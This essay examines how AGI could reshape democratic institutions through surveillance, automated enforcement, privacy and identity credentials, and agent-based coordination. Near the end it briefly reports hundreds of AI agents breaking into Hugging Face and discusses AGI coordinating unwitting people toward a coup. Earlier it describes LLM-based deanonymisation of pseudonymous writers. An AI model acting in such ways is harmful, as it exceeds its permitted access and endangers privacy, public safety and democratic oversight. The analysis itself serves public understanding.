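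Measuring the variable itself is important, as well as the health of the institution, because calm courts could mean either that few extra claims came in or that many did and the courts coped. The midterms are hard to interpret for the same reason. After the federal government cut its election protection teams in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up units to watch for harmful content. The quiet election may mean that these units worked or that they had little to stop. Ahmed thinks it is too early to tell.

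Another objection is that the list is true by definition, since predicting that AGI will make things cheaper is uninformative if AGI is cheap by definition. Bullock and colleagues give grounds for this objection when they write that "by definition" AGI may well have an absolute advantage over human decision-making in scalability, cost and quality. AI Impacts does include cost in its definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the definition of AGI that Bullock and colleagues borrow from Morris and colleagues covers only performance and generality, so an AGI could meet it and still cost more than a civil servant.

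Under that definition, the prediction of lower costs could turn out false. Suppose the first AGI costs 100 times as much as a paralegal for the same work. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. If the cost of running AGI fell at that rate, it would match the paralegal's after 6.6 halvings, or almost four and a half years. The prediction needs no calendar date because the delay is counted from AGI's arrival, but it does assume that the trend continues. Whether an institution depends on a particular cost is also a factual question, as the deepfake forecasts showed.

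Observables are a much weaker answer to the objection that people choose such lists with hindsight. Bullock and colleagues wrote when automated cameras, cryptocurrencies and deepfakes were already familiar, so their list may reflect the worries of 2025. Someone listing the telephone's political effects in 1880 might have thought of ministers giving orders to distant officials, but would probably have missed opinion polling by phone.

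The best protection against hindsight bias is to write forecasts down in advance and keep a record of the ones that fail. Kapoor and Narayanan do some of this for faked media. In 1912, amid fears about retouched photographs, a US bill would have made it a crime to edit a photo without the subject's consent, but it died in the Senate. In 2019 OpenAI held back its most capable GPT-2 models partly because people might use them to produce misinformation. People raised similar alarms before the 2020 election and after Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. In January 2024, this record gave good reason to doubt that deepfakes were about to decide elections, but not that they would become cheaper and more common.

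## What happens when watching and enforcing become cheap?

Two of Bullock and colleagues' six variables are legibility and the costs of monitoring and compliance. Legibility is how much a government can find out about people. Monitoring costs are what governments spend on checking whether people follow the rules, and compliance costs are what people spend on following them. AI could let governments find out far more about people and check on them far more cheaply, but people can also use AI to hide from the state.

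### What a state can read

A government can tax people, conscript them or pay them a pension only if it knows who they are. James C. Scott, who popularised the idea of legibility, contrasts local names with official ones in his Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). A local name such as "the miller's tall son" is clear to the man's neighbours but useless to a tax collector from the capital. States therefore use standardised names, which let a stranger identify the right person or road in any village. Birth registers and financial reporting rules also give officials information about people they have never met.

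In a Cato Unbound (2010) response to Scott, the political theorist Jacob Levy points out that besides recording society, planners reshape it, and sometimes break it, to make it easier to know, and that they often learn much of what they need. For example, if officials cannot work out who farms which part of a common field, they may divide it into registered plots. They can then tax each owner, but the villagers lose whatever was useful in the old arrangement.

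People are not necessarily freer under a state that knows little about them. In another Cato Unbound (2010) response, the economist Brad DeLong argues that such a state cannot curb bandits or powerful local families. But he also thinks a state that can read society cannot protect people from its own ideological terror, or even from its clumsiness. In terms of the narrow corridor, too little legibility goes with an Absent Leviathan, while a great deal makes a Despotic one possible.

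Until recently, governments stored far more information than anyone could review. A city with 10,000 cameras, for example, would record 240,000 hours of video a day, which would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. Police have therefore mostly looked at footage after somebody reported a crime. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI models could analyse such video continually. AI could also use emails to map who knows whom, and match this map against bank transfers and the places where cameras recorded each person. Officials would then need fewer forms and registers, because software could extract the facts they want from the data people leave behind.

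Faster investigation also affects people who left records years ago. Someone who criticised a government under a false name in 2016 was protected partly because identifying them would have taken an investigator too long. If the posts are still online, that protection disappears once an investigator can do it quickly.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows that large language models can already identify some people who write under pseudonyms. Earlier methods needed structured data, such as a table of film ratings, but this one works on ordinary text. A model picks out details that might identify the writer, such as a job or a home town. The system then searches for people with similar details, and a model reasons about the closest candidates to confirm or reject each match. An agent with full access to the internet identified users of Hacker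 News, a forum popular with programmers, and people who had taken part in Anthropic's AI-led interviews, which would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms. Their agent had high precision, meaning most of the matches it made were right. But a system with high precision can still fail to identify many people, and this method depends on how much people have revealed in their posts, a limit that would apply even to AGI.

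### Hiding from the state

People and firms can use the same technology to make themselves harder to monitor. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" between those who want society to be transparent and those who use AI to stay hidden. To conceal profits, for example, a business owner could have AI set up 300 companies that lend to and buy from one another, with consistent accounts and invented directors who have plausible careers. The volume of transactions may also hide people without anyone intending it. If billions of AI agents make purchases and sign contracts for their users, an inspector will find it much harder to notice the few transactions that matter.

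The inspector could use AGI as well, so better software alone does not determine whether people can evade taxes and rules. Control of the data probably matters more. An employee whose employer reports her wages to the tax office cannot hide them, however good her software is. A wealthy investor can choose which companies hold his assets and in which countries, so he has much more to gain from AI that devises complicated arrangements. AI could therefore make most people more legible to the state while helping the rich and organised criminals hide. This may be worse for democracy than a general rise or fall in legibility, because taxes and rules would then fall mainly on the people least able to avoid them.

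Digital forms of money have both helped and hindered law enforcement. Cash leaves no record of who paid whom, while a card payment records both parties, the amount and the time. According to Bullock and colleagues, the move away from cash has helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India. Yet Bitcoin and similar currencies have given criminals new ways to launder money, even though Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, records every transaction. The ledger lists addresses instead of names, so anyone can see a payment without learning who made it.

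This concealment can fail suddenly. If police connect one address to a person, for example through an exchange that checks its customers' passports, they can see every earlier payment the person made from it. AI could make such connections much easier to make, as it did with pseudonymous posts. It could also help launderers spread money across thousands of addresses in a pattern that looks like ordinary trade. Digital money was bound to change how much governments know about the economy, but the direction of the change was hard to foresee, as it was with printing and the internet. Bullock and colleagues do not measure the overall effect, and better cryptographic privacy tools could change it again.

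### Does cheap surveillance reduce protest?

Watching a whole population used to require a huge staff. Towards the end, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants (Lionel Page, *AI and democracy*, 2026). Page warns that a totalitarian state could instead assign an AI agent to each citizen to look for early signs of disloyalty, at a fraction of the cost.

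It is hard to measure whether surveillance reduces protest because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of China, avoids this problem by using weather that makes unrest more likely, since police purchases do not affect the weather. It compares how much this weather increased unrest in prefectures (administrative districts) where police had bought a lot of facial-recognition AI and in those where they had bought little.

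Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. A year after buying it, they hired fewer new officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks. The study draws on nearly three million government contracts and covers 9,267 protests, demands and threats that appeared in news reports between 2014 and 2020. One police contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

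The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's police AI cut the effect of unrest-prone weather by a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that recording a crowd achieves little unless software can identify the people in it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, so the result probably does not just reflect more modern local government.

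This evidence is good but not conclusive. In two of the four versions of the main analysis, the result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually want. Police did not buy AI at random, so the prefectures that bought a lot may differ in ways the study missed. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they are not claiming AI is the main source of China's political stability. And because they studied an autocracy, their results don't show how well courts and newspapers would restrain a democratic police force with the same tools.

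### What a fine costs when nobody escapes it

Cheap monitoring can make a law far harsher even if nobody rewrites it. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the standard economic account of why. People who consider breaking a rule weigh what they would gain against the penalty they can expect:

expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

Suppose a driver makes 500 rolling stops a year, slowing at stop signs without fully stopping. The fine is $200, and police catch 1 rolling stop in 1,000. She gets a ticket about once every two years, which costs her $100 a year on average. If cameras catch every rolling stop and nothing else changes, the same driving costs her $100,000 a year.

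| Share of rolling stops detected | Fine | Rolling stops a year | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 | 500 | $100 |
| All | $200 | 500 | $100,000 |
| All | $200 | 10 | $2,000 |
| All | $0.20 | 500 | $100 |

Hardly anyone would go on paying $100,000. The driver would begin making full stops, and if each one takes three extra seconds, that would add 25 minutes a year to her driving. Mistakes are a more serious problem. If she still rolls through a stop sign 10 times a year because she is distracted, she owes $2,000, or 20 times what she used to pay for doing it every day. If the cameras also misread 1% of her legal stops, she owes about another $1,000 for violations she didn't commit. Police officers made few such errors, at least partly because they watched so few stops.

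A legislature could lower fines once catching offenders becomes cheap. Governments often set high fines because catching more people is expensive and raising the fine is cheap. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey by Polinsky and Shavell (2005), covers how penalties should change with the chance of detection. The standard answer is to set the fine at the harm from an offence divided by that chance. If the average rolling stop does 20 cents' worth of harm, the fine should be $200 when police catch 1 in 1,000 and 20 cents when cameras catch them all.

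The harm from each rolling stop might really be $5, in which case the old fine was much too low and stricter enforcement would be an improvement. But someone would have to decide how large the new fine should be, a question legislators could ignore while police caught almost nobody. They would also have to allow for attitudes to risk, since drivers who enjoy taking chances may respond more to a small, certain fine than to a large one they will probably escape.

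### The Tesla recall

In 2022 American regulators had to deal with software programmed to make rolling stops. Many human drivers make them too, although they are mostly illegal, according to Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs*. Tesla had added the feature to a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software in October 2020. A car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the driver had switched the feature on, visibility was good, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

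These details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla recalled 53,822 cars after two meetings with the regulator in January 2022. It knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Tesla removed the feature with a software update, so owners did not have to bring in their cars.

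Bullock and colleagues use Tesla's rolling-stop recall as an example of perfect enforcement, at a standard that would seem draconian if a government applied it to human drivers. They also write that the software learned rolling stops from human driving, but according to the recall report, Tesla deliberately designed the feature and set conditions for its use.

Police have to catch human drivers one at a time, but Tesla's driving policy was the same in every car, so the regulator could examine it once and have it changed everywhere. No camera had to detect violations, and nobody paid a fine. If AGI systems come to drive cars, file taxes and run businesses for people, governments could use this kind of enforcement much more widely. It would spare people from ruinous fines, but they couldn't break a rule in an emergency unless the designers had allowed for it.

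### Discretion and bad laws

Many laws are tolerable only because officials do not always apply them. Legislators can write a simple rule and leave the exceptions to the judgement of police officers, who may wave on a driver rushing a child to hospital. Bullock and colleagues worry that perfect enforcement would remove this flexibility from existing laws.

People sometimes show that a law is out of date by breaking it. Several American states banned gay sex until 2003, when the Supreme Court struck down the bans. If police had detected and punished every breach, few gay couples in those states could have lived openly, and public opinion would probably have changed more slowly.

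One reply is that leniency keeps bad laws in place. While police fine only a few drivers, the rest have little reason to complain about a silly rule. If all of them got a $100,000 fine, the rule would be unlikely to survive the next election. Bullock and colleagues accept this and think automated enforcement will probably expose outdated and badly written laws, which legislators would then have to reform.

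This argument is convincing for rules that most voters break. It is much weaker for laws that burden an unpopular minority, such as the bans on gay sex, because the majority would not bear that burden and might approve of the enforcement. The Tesla recall does not support the argument, since it changed the cars and left the traffic laws unchanged.

Full enforcement might also be fairer. Some officers choose whom to pull over by race or neighbourhood, while a camera can record everyone who passes. But officials still choose where to put the cameras and which offences to automate. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the US tax authority, which uses automated software to audit people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The agency targets these claimants because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check, and the burden falls disproportionately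 on Black single mothers.

Bullock and colleagues hope that more capable AI could also check the complicated tax returns of the rich and so reduce this disparity. AI probably could check those returns, but rich taxpayers would have AI of their own, and the government would still have to be willing to pursue them.

A government could also detect every offence and punish only those it chooses. Officials with a list of every citizen's minor offences could charge a critical journalist with one of them and ignore the same offence by a party donor. This would be worse for liberty than perfect enforcement, which would at least treat the journalist and the donor alike. It would also give whoever controls the list the discretion that thousands of police officers and inspectors now exercise separately.

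### Robodebt

Enforcement can become cheap long before it becomes accurate. Under Robodebt, a scheme to recover welfare overpayments, the Australian government unlawfully demanded A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. That is about A$4,000 per person.

Its main fault was income averaging. A person's benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the scheme often spread their annual earnings evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, correctly reporting that she had no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits and gets a demand to repay some of those benefits. This illustrates Scott's worry, because officials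 used the annual figure, which was easy for them to read, instead of the fortnightly earnings that determined her benefits.

The government appointed the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and did not follow the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to a summary from APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission as calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission noted that the public was criticising Robodebt heavily by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it going for almost three more years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all the debts it had based wholly or partly on averages.

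A more capable system might have avoided the arithmetical error by getting payslips from employers, but it would not have made officials listen to the people who complained. Complaints could even become harder to win if better software attached pages of persuasive reasoning to every wrongful demand.

None of the systems discussed here is close to AGI. Facial recognition, pseudonym matching and Robodebt's averaging each do one job, so they cannot show how a government would use a system that could watch people, investigate them and decide their cases, or what would happen if the people under investigation also had AGI. They are better evidence that governments will use cheap monitoring when they have it and will not always stop when it goes wrong.

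### Watching the officials

Citizens can also use cheaper monitoring to watch officials. DeLong observes in his Cato Unbound response that states have not been very good at restraining their own officials, however much they know about society. Page describes Operação Serenata de Amor, a Brazilian project that a group of activists launched in 2016. Its software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them. With AGI, a group of this size could perhaps check every contract a ministry signs.

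But such a group can check only what it can obtain. In October 2025 the office of Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed doing so. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later reinvestigated six people whom the Robodebt royal commission had referred to it, and heard all 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises that decision. If officials can read citizens' messages but keep their own records closed, the state will gain power over society even if both have equally good AI.

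## How would people keep privacy and prove who they are?

As surveillance and convincing fakes become easier to produce, people have more reason to hide what they do and to check who they are dealing with. Bullock and colleagues therefore include both privacy-enhancing technologies and identity verification in their list. Privacy-enhancing technologies let people use or share data without exposing it. Identity verification is how a bank, website or public office checks who somebody is, or at least that they are a real person.

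Protecting privacy can conflict with proving identity. Making everyone show identification everywhere is the easiest way to stop impostors, but it would give the state a record of everything people do online. If everyone can stay anonymous, which is the easiest way to protect privacy, one person with AI can pose as a thousand. Bullock and colleagues imagine AGI that continuously verifies people from their bodies and behaviour, and they admit that this could turn into constant tracking. Much of the conflict would disappear if people could prove one fact about themselves and keep the rest private.

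### Proving one fact

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them to you and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and would get 20 right in a row less than once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers your friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

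A phone can prove that its owner is over 18 in a similar way:

1. A government office checks Alice's birth date and puts a digital credential on her phone. The office signs the credential with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody else can forge it.
2. An online wine shop sends the phone a random number and asks for proof that the owner is at least 18.
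3. The phone uses the credential and the random number to calculate a proof. The proof shows that the credential has a valid signature and an early enough birth date, but nobody can work out the signature or the date from it.
4. The shop checks the proof with the office's public key. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old proof.

The phone answers mathematical questions that a cheat would almost certainly fail, and it can send all the answers in one message instead of going through 20 rounds, as with the coloured balls.

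The European Union's new digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents, can already confirm that someone is over 18 without giving their birth date (The Legal 500, *European Digital Identity Wallets*, 2026). But if the phone shows the same signed statement in every shop, two shops can compare records and see that they had the same customer, so hiding the signature matters as much as hiding the birth date.

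Speed is no longer the main obstacle to proving identity privately. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a preprint on proving personhood online, describes a zero-knowledge method that takes less than a second on a phone and does not require governments to change how they issue credentials. The EU's model wallet includes the method in its software library, but the app does not turn it on. In September 2026, the identity company World released a free toolkit for building such proofs into phone apps, according to *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026).

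### Using data without seeing it

Homomorphic encryption lets a government calculate something from many people's records while the records stay encrypted. As a simplified example, suppose two people earn $30,000 and $50,000. They add secret random numbers, 7,412 and 1,090, and send a server only the results, $37,412 and $51,090. The server adds these without seeing either income and gets $88,502. Someone who knows only the total of the secret numbers, 8,502, subtracts it and gets the correct total income of $80,000. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows multiplication, and a computer can build any other calculation from those two operations.

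Bullock and colleagues hope that AGI systems could analyse encrypted data in this way. The main difficulty is that each step takes far more computation than the same step on ordinary data, and a large AI model performs an enormous number of steps. Confidential computing needs less computation because it decrypts the data, but only inside a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how AI and cryptography can support each other, suggests that a model could read a small firm's tax returns and bank statements this way and output only a certificate that the firm may bid for a government contract. The firm would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a flaw in the chip could expose all of the firm's data.

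Andrew Trask and colleagues call a broader approach "structured transparency", in which people share exactly the information a task needs. Bullock and colleagues summarise it as including methods for sharing particular facts without the whole dataset, checking that nobody has altered the data, and controlling what the recipient does with it later. Under Robodebt, for example, officials could have queried employers' payroll systems to check whether a claimant earned more than the limit in a given fortnight, and received only a verified yes or no.

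However, an official who asks enough narrow questions can work out private details. Seventeen yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole-dollar salary below $131,072. So a system like this also has to limit how many questions an official can ask, and somebody has to set that limit.

### Why detecting machines is not enough

Suppose a public agency asks for comments on a proposed rule and receives 1,000,000, of which machines posted 10%. The agency has a detector that is right 95% of the time for both machine and human comments. It flags 95,000 of the 100,000 machine comments, but also 45,000 of the 900,000 human ones, so about a third of the flagged comments are from people. If the agency deletes everything the detector flags, it loses those 45,000 human comments and still lets 5,000 machine comments through.

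If p is the share of comments from machines and a is the detector's accuracy, then

share of flagged comments that are human = (1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + pa]

The detector's flags are less reliable when machines post a smaller share of the comments. If machines posted only 1% of them, people would have written 84% of those flagged. If machines posted 10%, the detector would need to be about 99.9% accurate to bring the share of flagged comments written by people below 1%.

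Accuracy that high looks unlikely. Porcelli cites a study in which 4,600 people could not tell which personal profiles a language model had written. Porcelli also cites one in which judges who talked to both a person and a model mistook the model for the human 73% of the time. Software can also pass every challenge in a widely used version of CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to block bots, in no more attempts than a person needs.

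Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss some deception. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network of fake accounts can operate by reposting only text that real people wrote, which leaves no AI-written text to detect. A detector could also flag a comment that a citizen wrote with AI's help but sincerely believes. The agency mostly needs to know how many real people the comments represent. In 2017, long before today's language models existed, bots sent American regulators nearly 18 million comments on internet rules.

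Other common checks have their own weaknesses. Fees keep out poor people more than profitable fraudsters, and anyone can get several phone numbers. A selfie with a driving licence reveals far more than a website needs, and AI can increasingly fake it.

### One person, one credential

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer gives each person at most one. When Alice joins a forum, her phone combines a secret in the credential with the site's name to calculate a pseudonym. She always gets the same pseudonym there, so if the moderators ban her, she can't return under a new name. She gets a different pseudonym on every other site, and nobody can link her pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

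The proposal relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. People could still hand their accounts to AI, but the proposal limits how many accounts each person can hand over. Adler and colleagues also want several competing issuers, so that no single issuer can decide who takes part online. With five issuers, one person could have five credentials, which is far too few to fake a mass movement.

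A credential could also show that an AI agent works for a real person, who would lose access if the agent misbehaved. But *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, notes that no current credential can show whether someone has manipulated an agent's reasoning.

Three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, a company that sells proof of personhood. The paper does not recommend a particular scheme, but AI companies could profit from selling a remedy for a problem they helped create.

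### The European wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Certain private companies must accept it a year later. A government can run the wallet itself, appoint someone to do so, or recognise a private one. People do not have to use the wallet, and the law says those who don't must not be at a disadvantage.

The launch is going badly, though reports disagree about how badly. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time. Mediapool's *България и още две държави в ЕС няма да изпълнят крайния срок*, from Bulgaria, counts only three countries that will be late. The reports probably disagree partly because they define a launch differently. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant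 relying parties* reported that, weeks before the deadline, the Commission had not listed any national wallet as certified, and that one industry expert thought full certification could take until late 2027.

Germany has allocated €79.3 million to its digital identity wallet through 2026 and plans to launch it on 2 January. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* reports that the first version will not support logins under a pseudonym. It also describes a study, done for Germany's consumer federation, which found that companies could combine the signed credentials they receive to track a user across services.

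The wallet is also not yet a personhood credential as Adler and colleagues define it. European rules require it to create a separate pseudonym for each service, but Porcelli points out that a user can delete a pseudonym and get another, so a forum can't use pseudonyms to limit each person to one account.

Porcelli proposes a way to prove personhood with current wallets. Alice shows her wallet to a single registered issuer, which gives her browser a limited number of tokens. The issuer signs the tokens "blind", like someone who signs the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper and so marks a page they never see. She then spends one token at each site. The issuer can't see where she spends them, and each token shows the site that a person vouches for the visitor without revealing who. But until wallets limit each person to one pseudonym at the issuer, Alice can return under a new one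 and collect more tokens.

### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, issues its World ID credential after a device called the Orb scans a person's iris. Apps that accept World ID receive a zero-knowledge proof instead of the scan. The company says 18 million people, about 0.2% of the world's population, have enrolled and have used their credentials 150 million times. But authorities in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and several other places have banned World or taken action against it, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*.

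The company has also struggled to make money. It has laid off staff, plans to shrink in most of its markets and will charge apps to verify users, as Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports. In October it began offering its checks to banks, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). It now also offers verification by official document or selfie, which is easier to obtain than verification by iris scan but gives less assurance that a user is real.

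Iris scans make it hard for one person to enrol twice, but people cannot replace their irises if a scan leaks. A private issuer can also change its terms, leave a country or go bankrupt, and voters cannot remove its managers.

### Renting, theft and exclusion

People can sell access to their credentials. On Idena, an online network that tested its members to confirm they were human, organisers paid people for control of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 groups controlled at least about 40% of accounts. Porcelli also cites research on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25.

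At that price, someone who wanted to send the agency 100,000 fake comments could rent the credentials for $2.5 million. This would stop a prankster but probably not a foreign government. Issuers can make renting less attractive by letting credentials expire quickly, or by allowing each person only one account per site, so that anyone who rents out their account loses the use of it. A capable AI could also find a flaw in a wallet app and steal credentials without breaking any cryptography, and someone whose phone is lost or hacked might lose access to many services at once.

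A credential that most people have can exclude those who don't. Porcelli's scheme would shut out visitors from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable phone. Adler and colleagues worry about older people who find the technology difficult. If 2% of the 900,000 people who wrote to the agency had no credential, requiring one would exclude 18,000 people, fewer than the 45,000 the detector would wrongly exclude. But a credential rule would exclude the same people every time, while the detector's mistakes might fall on different people. A paper form or a visit to an office would let people without a credential take part.

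### Should officials be able to open protected data?

Privacy tools protect criminals as well as dissidents. Police may need a kidnapper's messages, and investigators cannot trace stolen money through records that nobody can open. Democracies already let police search a home with a warrant, so it seems odd to put data entirely beyond a court's reach. Bullock and colleagues suggest "authorized privacy piercing" in well-defined circumstances. They also describe "identity escrow", in which a service lets people reveal only parts of their identity. If the service held the rest, a court could order it to disclose it.

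Critics reply that an exception rarely stays narrow. A search warrant lets officers into one house, but a master key to encrypted data would let police, or anyone who stole it, read everyone's data. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. A legislature can also widen an exception without changing any software, by extending a power it created to investigate terrorism to cover tax evasion and then illegal protests.

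AGI would strengthen both arguments. Criminals with better tools would be harder to catch, while police could write convincing warrant applications almost for free. A judge who spends 20 minutes on each would need about two working years to read 10,000 of them. If the judge starts approving them unread, the exception will become general practice without any change in the law.

One compromise is to split the key, so that a judge, the police and a privacy regulator must each contribute a part. This protects against a thief or one corrupt official, but not against a government that controls all three. Porcelli describes another compromise, in which the mathematics behind a set of tokens reveals their owner only if someone uses them more often than the rules allow, and no official has to give permission. This works only for rules that a computer can check by counting, which excludes laws against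 crimes such as kidnapping.

The critics have the better argument against any key that opens everyone's data, because a single failure could expose a whole country. Their argument is much weaker against a court order for records that a company already holds on one suspect. Neither a key nor a court order can expose data that nobody collected, which is a strong reason to prefer zero-knowledge proofs for routine checks such as age.

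### Who gains from each design

| Design choice | Who gains most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only the state issues credentials | The state | It can cut off a critic by revoking one |
| A company issues them from its own scans | The private issuer | It sets the price and the terms |
| Several issuers compete | Citizens | They can leave an issuer they distrust |
| Sites receive ordinary signed credentials | The state and large platforms | They can match records across services |
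| Sites receive zero-knowledge proofs and separate pseudonyms | Citizens | Nobody has a trail to match, sell or seize |
| Someone keeps a list linking pseudonyms to names | The state | It can demand the list |

Some designs limit the damage from bad choices made elsewhere in the system. If the state revokes Alice's wallet under Porcelli's scheme, she gets no new tokens, but she can spend her old ones until they expire. With monthly tokens, she would have up to a month to challenge the decision, which is less time than most courts need.

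In Europe, the features that favour citizens are arriving last. Governments are launching wallets that can prove a person's legal identity, but zero-knowledge proofs are still switched off in the model app, and the limit of one pseudonym per person has been specified but not implemented. Once banks and public offices have built systems for ordinary signed credentials, they will have little reason to pay for a change that gives them less data.

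## Can groups coordinate in new ways, and can public bodies keep up?

Many worthwhile agreements are never made because it takes too long to find everyone concerned, negotiate with them and make sure they keep their word. AI agents could do much of this work, so Bullock and colleagues include coordination mechanisms on their list. The same agents could also send public offices far more claims, complaints and applications, which is why the list also includes scalability.

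### A bargain over noise

Suppose a workshop earns an extra $30,000 a year by running a loud machine at night. The noise disturbs 100 households, each of which would pay up to $500 a year for quiet, or $50,000 together. If the workshop has a legal right to make noise, the households could pay it $400 each to stop. The workshop would be $10,000 better off and each household $100 better off. If the households have a right to quiet, the workshop cannot afford to buy it from them, so the machine stops in either case. Economists call such a deal a Coasean bargain, after Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people could settle these disputes efficiently among themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

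In practice, making the deal costs a lot. Stopping the machine is worth $20,000 a year overall. If each of the 100 households has to spend $250 a year in time and legal fees on the deal, the total is $25,000, and the deal isn't worth making. If AI agents cut the cost to $5 per household, the total is only $500.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that agents could gather the information, negotiate and enforce the result. In this case a microphone could measure the noise, and a smart contract, software that carries out an agreement automatically, could pay the workshop after each quiet night. The neighbours might also agree to 20 noisy nights a year for urgent orders, which would suit both sides better than a complete ban or no rule.

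Even with easier negotiation, people can still gain by lying. Each household gains if it claims that the noise doesn't bother it and lets the others pay, and a capable agent could make that claim more convincing. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep private what a deal is worth to them, in general no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Better software cannot remove that limit. The outcome also depends on who starts with the legal right. If the workshop has the right to make noise, people who cannot spare $400 may have to live with it. Legislatures and courts would still have to assign these rights before the agents could start bargaining.

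Agents could also help people make conditional promises. A thousand tenants might each be willing to withhold rent from a negligent landlord, but only if at least 400 take part, so nobody wants to go first. Their agents could collect promises in secret and make them binding once 400 tenants had signed. This would strengthen society in the narrow corridor's balance of power between state and society, much as factory work once did by making strikes easier to organise.

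### Organisations staffed by agents

Bullock and colleagues expect "AI-native" organisations to emerge, with hundreds or thousands of AI agents working towards shared goals, and think these organisations may outcompete traditional hierarchies. A tenants' association with three employees could have its agents read every lease in a city and draft a complaint about each unlawful clause.

It is hard to say whether organisations would generally get bigger. Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because managing employees is often cheaper than negotiating a separate contract for every task. AI agents could make both cheaper, so the result could be a few enormous companies or loose networks of tiny ones. The enormous companies would be more dangerous for democracy because they could buy political influence more easily.

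An organisation with few human staff has few potential whistleblowers. An accountant told to hide a bribe can refuse, resign or call a journalist, but AI agents that simply follow instructions would do none of these.

Bullock and colleagues warn that somebody could also use AGI to coordinate large numbers of unwitting people towards a harmful end, such as a coup. For example, agents could hire drivers through one app, locksmiths through another and a crowd of supposed film extras through a third, without telling any of them the plan. Far fewer people would then know enough to betray the conspiracy. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed that agents can act together in harmful ways, but not that they can direct unwitting humans.

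People could defend themselves with agents of their own. A personal agent might check who is behind a job offer, warn its user about a manipulative message or find other people with the same complaint against a company. But this works only if the agent acts in its user's interest. If the agent came from a company that earns its money from advertising, it would hold intimate information about its user, and the company would have a reason to steer them. Users would be safer if they could switch easily between competing agents and take their data with them.

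Bullock and colleagues add that governments may have to restrict access to the most powerful coordination tools, as they do with dangerous biotechnology. This could stop some conspiracies, but it would also let whoever grants access decide which opposition groups can organise well.

### The Habermas Machine

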